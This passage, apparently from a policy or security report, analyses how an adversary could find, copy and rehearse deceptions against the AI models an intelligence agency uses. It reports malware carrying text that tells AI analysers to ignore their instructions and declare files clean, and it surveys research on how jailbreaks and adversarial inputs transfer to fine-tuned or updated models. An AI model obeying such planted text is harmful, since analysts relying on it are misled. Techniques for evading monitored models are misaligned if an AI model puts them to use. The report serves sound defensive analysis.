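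An adversary can exploit these gaps without knowing machine learning. A commander could have couriers from several districts read the same message aloud, run the recordings through a few public speech tools, and assign sensitive calls to the courier whose speech the tools transcribe least accurately. The agency's recogniser might handle that dialect better, but if its training data came from the same limited public sources, it would probably transcribe it poorly too.

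Keyword searches can miss coded speech even when the speech recogniser and translator both work correctly. If two men have agreed that "wedding" means an ambush, a search for "ambush" will not find their calls about it. A language model might detect that the men discuss a wedding every week, but only if it processes all their calls together.

### Linguists and repeated collection

A linguist who listens to the original recording can hear much of what the software leaves out. In the 2011 NSA memo, the analyst listed the speaker's tone, accent, mood and choice of words among the things a linguist needs to judge intent, and a written translation omits most of them.

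Of the software's errors, linguists are best placed to correct false alarms, because the software brings these to someone's attention. Wallace and colleagues cite a person who was arrested after Facebook mistranslated "good morning" in an Arabic post as "attack them". Anyone who read Arabic could have corrected the error. Some users now skip this check. According to +972 Magazine, Israeli commanders in the West Bank can read intercepts in Hebrew and choose people to arrest without knowing Arabic or asking the unit's language centres.

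A missed call is a harder problem, and checking a random sample of discarded calls would help only a little. If a group made 50 calls and the tools discarded them all, linguists who listened to one discarded call in a thousand would have about a 5% chance of hearing any of them (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The sample would be more useful for finding which languages and dialects the tools handle badly.

There are also too few linguists to do much more. In Bloomberg Government's *Silicon Valley AI Keen to Solve US-Ukraine Translator Shortages*, the chief executive of LILT said that the US government had 83% of the Slavic linguists it required, and that the intelligence community needed at least 100 more. He was repeating what officials had told him, and his company sells an alternative to human linguists, but the shortage he described is consistent with the NSA's own complaint.

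Stored recordings give an agency more chances to understand a call. The 2006 NSA memo describes searches that analysts could repeat over months of past traffic as they learned new terms. If an informant later explains what "wedding" means, an analyst can search the old calls again. A better recogniser can also process recordings that an earlier one garbled. People tend to discuss a plan more than once, so the agency may collect the same information from another speaker whose dialect the tools handle well. These chances help less when everyone in the group speaks the same dialect or uses the same code, because the software will probably make the same mistake each time. A second search can also come too late, as it would if an analyst found the quarry call after Thursday.

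## How an adversary identifies the model and gets access to it

An adversary who wants to rehearse a deception on an agency's translator, image detector or language model first has to find out which product the agency uses. Public sources often name the vendor but give few details about how the agency has set up the product. Getting the same product, or a similar one, is usually easier than identifying it.

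### Identifying the model

Vendors and agencies both have reasons to disclose more than a cautious security officer would like. A vendor can use a sale to an intelligence agency to reassure other customers, while an agency has to answer to Congress and sometimes to judges. The details that come out this way are useful but incomplete:

| Type of source | What it disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
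| Press release | Microsoft put GPT-4 into its top-secret cloud | Which release of GPT-4, and whether Microsoft changed it |
| Contract record | The government ordered SYSTRAN's translation software | Whether any agency uses it on intercepts |
| Testimony to Congress | NGA Maven has more than 30,000 active users | Which companies worked on its detectors |
| Court filing | Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material | How much training, and which public model it started from |

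Job advertisements can add technical detail. A contractor that needs a cleared engineer with experience of a particular model or cloud generally has to say so. An advertisement is weaker evidence than a contract, since the contractor may be hiring for a bid it later loses. A foreign intelligence service can also use traditional methods, such as recruiting one of the contractor's engineers as a source.

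Intelligence agencies disclose less than the Pentagon. The Pentagon named the eight companies for its classified networks, but the NSA's deputy director would not say which models his agency uses, and the FBI did not name the vendors of its most important AI systems. An adversary who relies on public sources is therefore more likely to get a shortlist than a single name.

The exact version is rarely public either, but the Pentagon has made it easier to guess by asking vendors to deliver new models within 30 days of their public release. Suppose three leading developers each release a model every 60 days, and the Pentagon always takes the full 30 days to install it. The classified network would always be running either a developer's current public model or the one before it, so the adversary would have six candidates to test. The true number is probably higher, because the Pentagon may miss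 its target and the rule does not apply to the CIA, but a government could afford to test dozens.

The instructions an agency gives the model with each document are harder to guess. If an analyst asks for a summary of a batch of supply messages, the model may mention an odd order for blood supplies, but it may leave the order out if the analyst asks only for reports of troop movements. A deception unit that doesn't know the instructions has to prepare messages that work under many plausible instructions.

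Filters also make it harder to predict whether an attack will work. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a test at the software company JFrog with a malicious file that opened with text of a kind AI models usually refuse to handle. Gemini identified the malware when Cohen used it as a chatbot, but a filter blocked its answer when the request came through Google's programming interface, so an adversary who knew only that a target used Gemini could not have predicted the result. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Alibaba's Qwen all analysed the file correctly, while filters blocked Claude however Cohen used it. A trick that works only because of commercial Claude's filters might fail against Claude Gov, which runs without them.

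The most important detail an adversary lacks may be which task each model performs. An adversary could learn from newspapers that the NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos, spend months tuning false messages to it, and still not affect the model that sorts the intercepts, if that is a different model.

### Getting access

An adversary with a shortlist can reach most of the candidates by at least one of these routes:

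| Route | What the adversary gets | What the vendor can see |
|---|---|---|
| Account with the vendor | The public version | Prompts, answers and account details |
| Reseller or proxy | The public version | Prompts and answers, but often not who the user is |
| Download | The weights of an open-weight model | Nothing after the download |
| Distillation | An imitation of the model | The queries used to build it, but not later tests |

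American vendors try to control access through accounts and resellers by restricting which countries they serve and setting terms of use. The best evidence that this does not keep out determined users is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an 8 September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of training their own models on the outputs of American ones, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They estimate that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) in millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

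According to the advisory, the companies sent requests through the vendors' own interfaces, through cloud providers, and through aggregators, which sell access to many vendors' models and automatically obscure details about the user. They also used "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that get around the vendors' regional restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. When a vendor blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. The companies reached recent models as well as old ones. Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and by mid-2026 Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data.

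Some of the advisory's dates look wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their developers released them in August and September 2025. Still, other sources support the general picture. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year. Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that Google documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, and that Microsoft's researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in 2024. These companies are not neutral, because they compete with the Chinese developers, but they hold the access records.

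China rejected the advisory the next day. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that the Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless. The ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. The two governments agree about the technique, which the advisory calls legitimate and useful, but disagree about whether the Chinese companies did anything wrong.

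The advisory shows only that Chinese organisations could query the newest American models on a very large scale despite the vendors' restrictions. None of this is evidence that anyone has rehearsed a deception. The abilities the companies reportedly extracted, such as programming, legal work and customer service, are what a developer would want in a commercial product.

A deception unit could use the same routes with much less traffic. If it tested 50 batches of messages on six models and revised each batch 20 times, it would send 6,000 requests, or about 67 a day over three months. The agencies advise vendors to look for signs such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, or requests at the volume of a large business. A patient unit would show neither sign, but the vendor might still notice the content, since few ordinary customers repeatedly ask for summaries of what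 look like an army's supply messages.

The advisory also recommends that vendors subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This could also mislead a deception unit, which would be rehearsing with answers that the agency's copy of the model would not give. But the vendor would first have to suspect the account, and the agencies report that Chinese developers already check for such countermeasures.

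If an agency uses an open-weight model, an adversary can download the published weights and rehearse attacks on them in private, though without the agency's instructions, filters or fine-tuning. For example, OpenAI publishes the weights of GPT-oss-20b, which is on the advisory's list of distilled models.

When a model's weights are secret, an adversary can use an imitation as an imperfect surrogate, as Wallace and colleagues showed with commercial translators. The adversary may not even have to build the imitation, because any country can download the weights of DeepSeek models that, according to the advisory, learned partly from Claude and GPT. How useful these models are as surrogates depends on whether distillation passes on a model's weaknesses along with its abilities.

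Imitations also go out of date. Axios reports that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued that distilled models may not keep their abilities over time as methods of detecting distillation improve. An adversary's imitation would likewise become less accurate each time the agency installed a new model.

### Rehearsal against antivirus products

Access to a model matters only if adversaries use it to practice attacks. The longest record of such practice comes from antivirus software, because attackers can obtain the same products their victims use.

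Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes the best-known case that involves machine learning. Two researchers attacked Cylance, an antivirus product that used a neural network to decide whether a file was malicious. They chose it partly because it was publicly available. By studying their own copy, they found a bias in how it scored files and used it to make malicious files look harmless. One hacking tool's score rose from −852 to 999, on a scale from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). The method worked on all ten of the leading malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. One of the researchers told SearchSecurity that the analysis, attack and write-up took about a week in total (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*).

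The bypass succeeded in 50% of Cylance's own tests, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. Even at that rate, an attacker would need only two attempts on average, and CERT/CC judged that the effort would be low either way. CERT/CC also warned that the researchers' approach would probably expose similar weaknesses in other security products that use machine learning.

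Cylance released a patch three days after the researchers published their work, but in September the researchers found that their method still worked on the home edition. Cylance told them it had fixed the enterprise edition, but they could not verify this. An adversary with access to a public language model would have much the same problem, since it could test the version on sale but not the one its target uses.

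The comparison with language models has limits. Cylance's model ran on the customer's own computer, so the researchers could examine all of it, as they could with an open-weight model but not with one behind a vendor's interface. Skylight Cyber was also a security company showing what was possible, not a state preparing an operation.

Criminals, however, have paid to test their attacks in advance. On 27 May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four websites that offered "crypting", which disguises malicious software, and counter-antivirus tools, which help it avoid detection. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* connects the sites to known ransomware groups. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* names AVCheck.net as one of the four and reports that criminals used the sites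 to test their software against real antivirus products.

At least one state also appears to have tested its malware against antivirus software before using it, and the vendor found out. In 2019 the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky described a hacking group that it believed to be Uzbekistan's State Security Service. VICE's *Researchers Say They Uncovered Uzbekistan Hacking Operations Due to Spectacularly Bad OPSEC* reports that the group had installed Kaspersky's antivirus on the computers where it wrote its malware, presumably to see whether the product would detect it. But the group left the reporting feature on, so the antivirus sent copies of suspicious files to Kaspersky, which obtained some of the malware before the group had used it.

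Sophos, a British security company, used its own products to monitor attackers in a similar way. SecurityWeek reports that Sophos found Chinese hackers controlling some of its devices and installed monitoring software on those devices, which revealed a previously unknown method of attack. The hackers were looking for ways to break into firewalls, not to deceive a model, but both cases show that a vendor can sometimes watch an adversary prepare. A state that learned from them would rehearse on downloaded weights, on a computer with no connection to the vendor.

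### Malware that addresses AI analysts

Security companies now use language models to examine suspicious files, and some malware authors have begun to include text meant to deceive those models. This is closer to deceiving an intelligence agency's model, because in both cases a language model reads material an adversary wrote.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early, crude attempt to deceive AI models that check files for malware. In June 2025, someone anonymously uploaded an unfinished malicious program to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. The program contained a message telling any AI model to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The message failed on both models that Check Point Research tried, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. It is not known who wrote the program or why. If the writer tested the message at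 all, it was not on these models, since a single trial would have exposed the failure.

Later attempts were more numerous and somewhat more successful. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a study from Cisco's security research group Talos, examined 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026, in four families of malware. The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Many malware writers seem to copy these techniques without refining them. One comment, written to persuade AI models that a script is harmless and only generates prime numbers, appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four actors. Fetterman notes that such text has to be readable, so defenders can always search for it. Such a search would not help against the false supply messages in the invented example, which contain no instructions to a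 model.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) attributes a malicious Mac program to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and other failures, which could lead an AI model to abandon its analysis. The messages imitate the format of an automated analysis tool's own prompts, so the developer probably knew something about such tools. SentinelLABS did not report whether the messages worked or which model they targeted.

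In the other case, ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports that UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, attacked a target in Ukraine with a script that contained a decoy request of the kind AI models refuse. The decoy was apparently meant to make a model stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET infers that UAC-0099 expected the target's defences to include AI. This is reasonable, because the group had checked for well-known analysis tools in other recent attacks.

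No public case appears to show a state rehearsing a deception on a model because an intelligence agency uses that model. The North Korean and Russian cases come closest, but the published evidence does not connect either of them to an intelligence agency's model or show that whoever wrote the text tested it beforehand. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no state has done this, because rehearsal on downloaded weights leaves no record with the vendor, and an agency that discovered such a deception would have good reason to keep quiet.

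States may also have less reason to rehearse than malware authors. A malware author can often see whether a program got through, but an adversary who plants false messages usually cannot see whether they misled the agency.

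## Whether deception rehearsed on the public version works on the classified copy

A deception unit that has refined false messages on a public model can't check whether they also work on the agency's classified copy, because the air gap keeps it from seeing that copy's answers. No one has published a test of this on a real classified copy. But researchers have run many similar experiments on other models, in which they prepare an attack on one model and then try it on a newer version or a fine-tuned copy.

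### Measuring transfer

The natural measure is the transfer rate:

transfer rate = (inputs that fool both models) / (inputs that fool the surrogate)

Suppose the unit tries 50 batches of false messages on the public version. The public version misreads 40 of them, and the classified copy would misread 30 of those 40. The transfer rate is 30/40, or 75%. The rate excludes the ten batches that failed in rehearsal because the unit would never send them.

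Published figures don't always use this definition. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments closest to the classified case, but it divides by all attempts. In this example that would give 30/50, or 60%, so its percentages tend to understate the transfer rate.

A high transfer rate also doesn't prove that the rehearsal helped, because some false messages would fool the classified copy without it. If 70% of unrehearsed batches fooled the copy, rehearsal would have raised the unit's chances by only five percentage points. That rate could well be high, since armies have long misled human analysts with messages they never tested.

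### Why aligned gradients predict transfer

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gave a mathematical explanation. An attacker wants to raise a model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. For each pixel in a picture, software can calculate how much the loss would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. The list of these values is the gradient, which gives the direction of change that raises the loss fastest.

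An attacker who can't inspect the target computes the surrogate's gradient instead and changes the picture in that direction. Let *ĝ* be the surrogate's gradient and *g* the target's. For a small change of fixed size, the attack achieves this fraction of the damage that an attacker with full access to the target could do:

R = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖) = cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients, and the double bars stand for a gradient's length. If the gradients point the same way, R is 1, and rehearsing on the surrogate works as well as rehearsing on the target. At 60° the attack has half its full effect, and at 90° it has none.

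Besides alignment, transfer depends on the size of the target's gradient and the stability of the surrogate. A target with a small gradient hardly responds to small changes in its input, so it is hard to fool however well the surrogate matches it. If retraining a surrogate on slightly different data would change its loss a lot, an attack built on it may exploit a quirk that no other model has. Simple surrogates therefore often work better than complex ones. Demontis and colleagues confirmed the theory on classifiers for handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. In the digit test, they trained the surrogate on different images from the target's and never queried the target.

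A fine-tuned copy starts from the public model's weights, so the two models' gradients are perfectly aligned at first and diverge as fine-tuning continues. How far they diverge depends on the amount of fine-tuning, which Anthropic has not disclosed for Claude Gov.

The theory fits language models less well because it holds for small changes, and text can't be changed by small amounts. Nothing lies between the word "fuel" and the word "blood". A unit that uses a vendor's interface also can't compute gradients, so it has to revise by trial and error. The formula is then only an analogy. If two models react to edits in similar ways, an edit that helps against one will probably help against the other.

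### Attacks on fine-tuned image models

The early evidence comes from image classifiers. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, downloaded three public models and computed one noise pattern for each, changing no pixel by more than 5% of its range. They then added each pattern to pictures given to copies of that model fine-tuned on ten other tasks, such as recognising car models, pets or house numbers. They computed the patterns without using those tasks or the fine-tuned weights.

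The fine-tuned copies of the three models then misclassified 72.2%, 77.8% and 95.3% of pictures on average. The attack worked by disturbing the layers closest to the input, which detect edges and textures. Ban and Dong had noticed that fine-tuning changes these layers least, presumably because edges look much the same in every kind of picture.

These averages make the attack look more dependable than it was. For the first model, the error rate was about 95% on pets but only 11% on house numbers. The figures also include pictures the models would have misclassified anyway. Ban and Dong tested each pattern at four stages of the computation and reported the best result, a choice an attacker without access to the target couldn't make.

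Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, moved from classifiers to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), an open-weight model that outlines objects in pictures. They attacked three kinds of fine-tuned descendant, using only the public SAM:

| Descendant's task | Measure | No attack | Simple attack | Xia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
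| Outlining organs in CT scans | Overlap with correct outline (higher is better) | 81.88 | 40.83 | 5.22 |
| Outlining shadows | Error rate (lower is better) | 1.43 | 4.31 | 12.46 |
| Finding camouflaged objects | Similarity to correct outline (higher is better) | 0.883 | 0.372 | 0.360 |

The simple attack was nearly as good as the new one on camouflaged objects but much weaker on CT scans, which, unlike camouflage photographs, don't look like SAM's original training pictures. This agrees with Xia and colleagues' theoretical result that each layer altered by fine-tuning changes the gradient a little, and that these changes multiply through the network. They added random noise to the surrogate's gradient to imitate fine-tuning they couldn't observe, and this restored much of the attack's lost strength. Satellite images also differ from ordinary photographs, so a simple attack on an agency's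 imagery tool would probably weaken as it did on the CT scans.

Later work both supports and qualifies these results. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) examined 352 models fine-tuned from 21 families of public models, and concluded that building on a public model leaves a system vulnerable to attackers who know only part of how it was built. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) argues that earlier attacks on SAM's image encoder are not guaranteed to transfer to downstream models, and that researchers have barely verified whether they do.

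An attack also may not transfer between models that share a name. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) tested one attack on several variants of SAM. HQ-SAM, whose architecture is close to the original's, was easier to mislead than MobileSAM, a lightweight version. A slimmed-down model on an agency's drone may therefore be somewhat harder to mislead than the full model in its data centres.

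In all these experiments, the researchers could edit the image directly. An army would have to alter the scene being photographed, and the alteration would have to remain effective after the camera captured it and after the model was fine-tuned.

### Attacks on fine-tuned language models

Tan and colleagues asked the same question about language models, using jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. Their attacker has the weights of a public model and knows that someone has fine-tuned it, but never sees the fine-tuned copy or its answers. The deception unit is in the same position, except that it lacks the weights, which leading vendors keep secret.

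The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models, each on five tasks in general instructions, programming or mathematics. The models had 7 to 13 billion weights each, which is small by current standards. The researchers then tried to make the fine-tuned copies comply with 100 harmful requests. An established method that used only the public model produced jailbreaks that also worked on the copies in 9% to 40% of attempts, depending on the model. A new method raised this to between 63% and 89%.

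The new method succeeded because the researchers first fine-tuned their own copies of the public model, on tasks other than the target's, and observed which jailbreaks survived. They then used patterns in the public model's internal activity to predict which jailbreaks would survive on an unseen copy, with an accuracy of about 75% or higher for one Llama 2 model. An adversary could do much the same by fine-tuning copies of an open-weight model on old military messages and keeping only the deceptions that work on every copy.

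The researchers also checked whether other common changes to a model would stop the attack. Compressing the weights to save memory changed the success rate by at most six percentage points, and sometimes raised it. Further training on human preferences lowered it by 5 to 13 points. The largest drop came from the researchers' own defence, in which the fine-tuner first secretly rearranges and rescales the weights without changing the model's answers. This cut the success rate to between 18% and 31% on four model families, although Tan and colleagues concede that an attacker with access to the protected weights might get around it.

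This is good evidence that fine-tuning alone doesn't remove a model's weaknesses. Ghanem (2026) claims more broadly in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that organisations share blind spots if they license the same model or fine-tune from the same base, however independent they are otherwise. The article is mostly an argument about software security and doesn't measure whether this happens in intelligence work. Tan and colleagues' experiments don't settle that question either, because they tested jailbreaks, which make a model break its rules, while a false supply message relies on the model doing its ordinary job.

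### What separates the two versions

A classified copy may differ from the public version in more ways than fine-tuning. The table's middle column follows published experiments where they exist. The right-hand column is mostly inference, because researchers have tested few of these differences on believable lies.

| Difference | Transfer of jailbreaks and pixel tricks | Transfer of plausible false messages |
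|---|---|---|
| Release date | Mostly broken between major generations | Unknown, probably weakened |
| Fine-tuning | Largely intact, sometimes weakened | Probably intact |
| Refusal behaviour | Weakened | Probably intact |
| Hidden instructions | Nearly intact | Possibly broken |
| Filters | Anything from intact to broken | Probably intact |
| Retrieved documents | No direct evidence | Probably weakened |
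| Image preprocessing | Weakened or broken | Does not apply to text |
| Neighbouring reports | No direct evidence | Probably weakened |

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) provides the best measurement of how well jailbreaks transfer between models released at different times. Mitra used software to evolve jailbreaks separately against four generations of Gemma, Google's open-weight family, and then replayed each collection on the other three. The jailbreaks succeeded in 12.3% to 33.7% of attempts on the generation they were developed on, but in only 1.4% to 7.9% on the others. The success rate of those developed on Gemma 3 fell from 33.7% to 2.4% on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of the successful ones carried over.

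The replayed attacks still had some effect. On Gemma 3, for example, jailbreaks from other generations avoided a refusal about 45% of the time, but the answers were usually harmless. The first version of Mitra's paper counted all of these answers as successes, which overstated transfer by a factor of 6 to 16.

Gemma's generations also differ in size and architecture, so this is weak evidence about the smaller updates that vendors release between generations. *REPRO* (2026), a study of automated attacks, reports that jailbreaks for Grok-2 often worked on later versions of Grok with minimal changes, but it did not measure this systematically. There is little other evidence, and *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that most safety studies test models at a single point in time.

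Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less often when handling classified material. An attack that relies on refusal, such as a decoy request meant to make a model stop work, could therefore succeed on commercial Claude and fail on Claude Gov. When Tan and colleagues instead added examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data, the success rate of jailbreaks fell by 3 to 20 points. Neither change should affect how well a false order for fuel works, because it gives a model no reason to refuse.

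Tan and colleagues found that adding reminders to behave safely lowered the success of jailbreaks by only two to five points. That result is a poor guide to the effect of an agency's hidden instructions, which would set a task such as summarizing troop movements or ranking by urgency. These instructions determine what the model includes and omits, so they could break a deception that depends on a particular omission.

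**Filters.** One filter that Tan and colleagues tested looks for unnatural text. It stopped none of their jailbreaks because they read naturally enough. Commercial filters can have a much greater effect. In JFrog's test, one blocked Gemini's analysis of a malicious file. For classified work, OpenAI runs its own classifiers to look for forbidden uses, but summarizing supply messages is not a forbidden use, even if the messages are false.

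The public version receives only what the deception unit gives it. The classified copy may also receive documents from the agency's files and other reports from the same day, some of which may contradict the false messages. *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that language models of the time were "highly brittle" when retrieved documents conflicted, whether or not the researchers had fine-tuned them for the task. Training a model to tell misleading documents from sound ones made it significantly more robust.

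Brittleness harms the agency, because one false document can spoil a correct answer, but it also harms the adversary, which can't rehearse with documents it has never seen. The unit can invent documents that the model is likely to read alongside the false one, such as a report of empty barracks, and check whether its story survives them. But it can't know whether the agency has something more damaging, such as a human source who has seen the brigade leave.

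**Image preprocessing.** Before a model analyses a picture, software resizes it and adjusts its colours, and an agency's software may do this differently from the public product. The RAND researchers found that even slight resizing can defeat a patch. Ban and Dong describe a second obstacle, which is that average brightness and contrast differ between collections of pictures. They raised the average success on one model from about 67% to 72% by preparing their patterns for many possible values, so an attacker can overcome part of this problem without knowing the agency's settings.

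### Fragile tricks and believable lies

The experiments so far mostly concern tricks, meaning inputs that exploit an accident of how a model processes pixels or words. A trick has little effect on a person, and there is no particular reason for it to keep working after the developer trains a new model. The false supply messages instead give the model evidence for a false conclusion, which the model draws because the evidence supports it.

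It seems plausible that believable lies survive version changes better than odd strings of characters do. A developer might train away a model's weakness to such strings, but every useful model has to form conclusions from the documents it receives. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) altered paragraphs and measured how often each one convinced a model. Models relied too heavily on how closely a paragraph matched the question. Many changes of style that make a text more convincing to people had no effect on the models or made it less convincing to them. If newer models keep this preference, a message that closely matches what analysts ask about would remain persuasive after an update.

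Apparently, no one has published an experiment that tests this by tuning plausible false reports on one version of a model and replaying them on the next, alongside tricks for comparison. The two closest studies test other kinds of persuasion, and their results suggest different answers.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) used human persuasion techniques to divert AI agents from their tasks, and attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average. It measured transfer between different models, mostly from other vendors, rather than between versions of one model. Its attacks also instructed the agent to act, which a false report does not do.

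The other study suggests that resistance to persuasion can change abruptly. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, put 7,826 harmful requests to three of Anthropic's models. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the answer was harmful.

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
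| Fixed tricks, such as ciphers and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated search, guided by the model's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed tricks almost never worked, and the success of persuasion varied widely between model versions. Persuasion's success rate was 18 times as high on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, while the rate for repeated search less than doubled. Franco didn't replay the same prompts on each model and used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase.

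Franco's result is still weak evidence about false reports. The persuasive prompts tried to get a model to comply with requests it would refuse, and developers deliberately adjust refusals with each release. They have less reason to change how a model summarises a fuel order.

The deceptions most likely to transfer to the classified copy are also the ones that least need rehearsal. If a batch of messages would convince a careful officer who had the same documents, it will probably convince any competent model, public or classified, so the unit gains little from testing it. Rehearsal helps more when a deception depends on the habits of one model, but that kind is also the most likely to fail on a different version. A public model can also point out errors that the writer missed but another reader would notice, such as an order for blood supplies with no explanation. Correcting these should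 help against almost any reader. This may be the most dependable benefit of rehearsal, though a sharp colleague could provide some of it.

An agency could run the missing experiment without much difficulty because it can use both versions. Its staff could write several hundred false reports, tune half of them on the public version, then run all of them through the classified copy before and after an update. Comparing the two halves would show how much the tuning contributed.

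### Both sides of the 30-day rule

The Pentagon wants the latest models on its networks within 30 days of their public release. This schedule helps or hurts an adversary, depending on how long its deception has to last.

The rule helps an adversary because it leaves the vendor little time to fine-tune the classified copy, which therefore stays close to a model on public sale. If an agency kept one model for years, the vendor might stop selling that version, and an adversary without a saved copy of the weights could no longer rehearse on it.

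The rule also gives the adversary a head start. Each new model reaches the public up to 30 days before it reaches the classified network, so a deception unit can start testing messages on it before analysts on that network have used it. The unit won't know which day the agency switches models, but it can prepare messages that work on both. Suppose 80% of its drafts fool the current model and 30% of those also fool the new one. About 24% of drafts then work on both, so the unit needs roughly 170 drafts to get 40 usable ones. It could produce that many in an afternoon with a language model.

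The case for the rule is that an adversary can't prepare for a model that doesn't exist yet. The Department of War also calls for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt" in the memorandum that contains the rule. Mitra's results suggest that fast updates could work against tricks, since most of those tested stopped working on the next generation of Gemma. The adversary wouldn't know that a trick had failed, because it can't see the agency's summaries.

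Frequent model replacement threatens long deceptions most. Suppose an army uses false radio traffic to maintain an imaginary division for a year, and the agency changes its model every 60 days, or about six times. If the story has an independent 95% chance of surviving each change, it has about a 74% chance of surviving the year (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). At 80% per change, that falls to 26% (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The army can tune each month's new messages to the newest public model, but it can't take back the old ones. They stay in the agency's files, and retrieval may feed them to a model the army didn't write them for. Physical decoys have a similar problem, since an army may need weeks to rebuild them after a new detector comes out.

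However, newer models are not always harder to fool. Gemma 3 was easier to jailbreak than Gemma 2, and persuasion worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. An agency that installs every release promptly, after at most a month of testing, will also install the ones that are easier to fool.

On balance, the rule probably favours an adversary whose deception is made of text and has to work for only a few weeks, such as the supply messages before a border build-up. It works against anyone who has to maintain a deception through several model releases, especially if the agency runs its stored messages through each new model and has an analyst check any batch that the old model marked as routine and the new one does not.

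## Whether models from different vendors fail in the same way

An adversary who doesn't know which model an agency uses can still deceive it if one false message misleads every model it is likely to use. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies now have several model developers to choose from, but this makes deception harder only if their models make different mistakes. Apparently no one has published a test of this with false intelligence reports. Researchers have measured shared mistakes on exam questions, forecasts, altered photographs and harmful requests, and the results vary considerably by task.

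### The idea of monoculture

One disease can destroy a whole field if every plant in it is the same variety. Ghanem traces the computing version of this argument to *CyberInsecurity*, a 2003 report on the dangers of Microsoft's dominance, in which Daniel Geer and colleagues applied it to operating systems. If almost every computer runs the same software, one exploit works on almost all of them. Computers that run different software may be just as easy to attack individually, but the attacker needs a new exploit for each kind of software.

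Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan extended the argument to decisions in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation that adopts it, yet produce worse results overall than separate, noisier judgements, because the organisations all make the same errors (described in Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, *Monoculture Robust Learning*, 2026). Intelligence agencies could have the same problem. If one vendor's model writes the best summaries, each agency has a good reason to choose it, but a deception that gets past it will then mislead them all.

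Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, broadened the term to cover similar but not identical systems, such as those that share training data or start from the same foundation model. They measured how often all the systems failed the same person and divided this by the rate expected if failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means the systems fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together.

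Sharing training data reliably raised the ratio in the researchers' tests. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, which surprised them. Systems failed together more when the researchers trained only a small layer on top of an unchanged model than when they fine-tuned the whole model. Two vendors who fine-tune the same public image model may therefore end up with tools whose ordinary errors differ. That difference may not protect them from deliberate attacks, because noise computed on a public image model often works against several models fine-tuned from it.

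Vendors that build models from scratch still train them on much of the same public text. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the risk with a simple case. Suppose a dialect accounts for one in 10,000 recordings, and several developers train their speech models on the same random sample of 20,000. There is about a 14% chance that the sample contains no recording in that dialect (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14). If it contains none, all the models may fail on the dialect, however many developers there are and however accurate their models are otherwise. Retraining a model on the same sample won't help much, because the sample has no information about the dialect.

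### Three models and one false message

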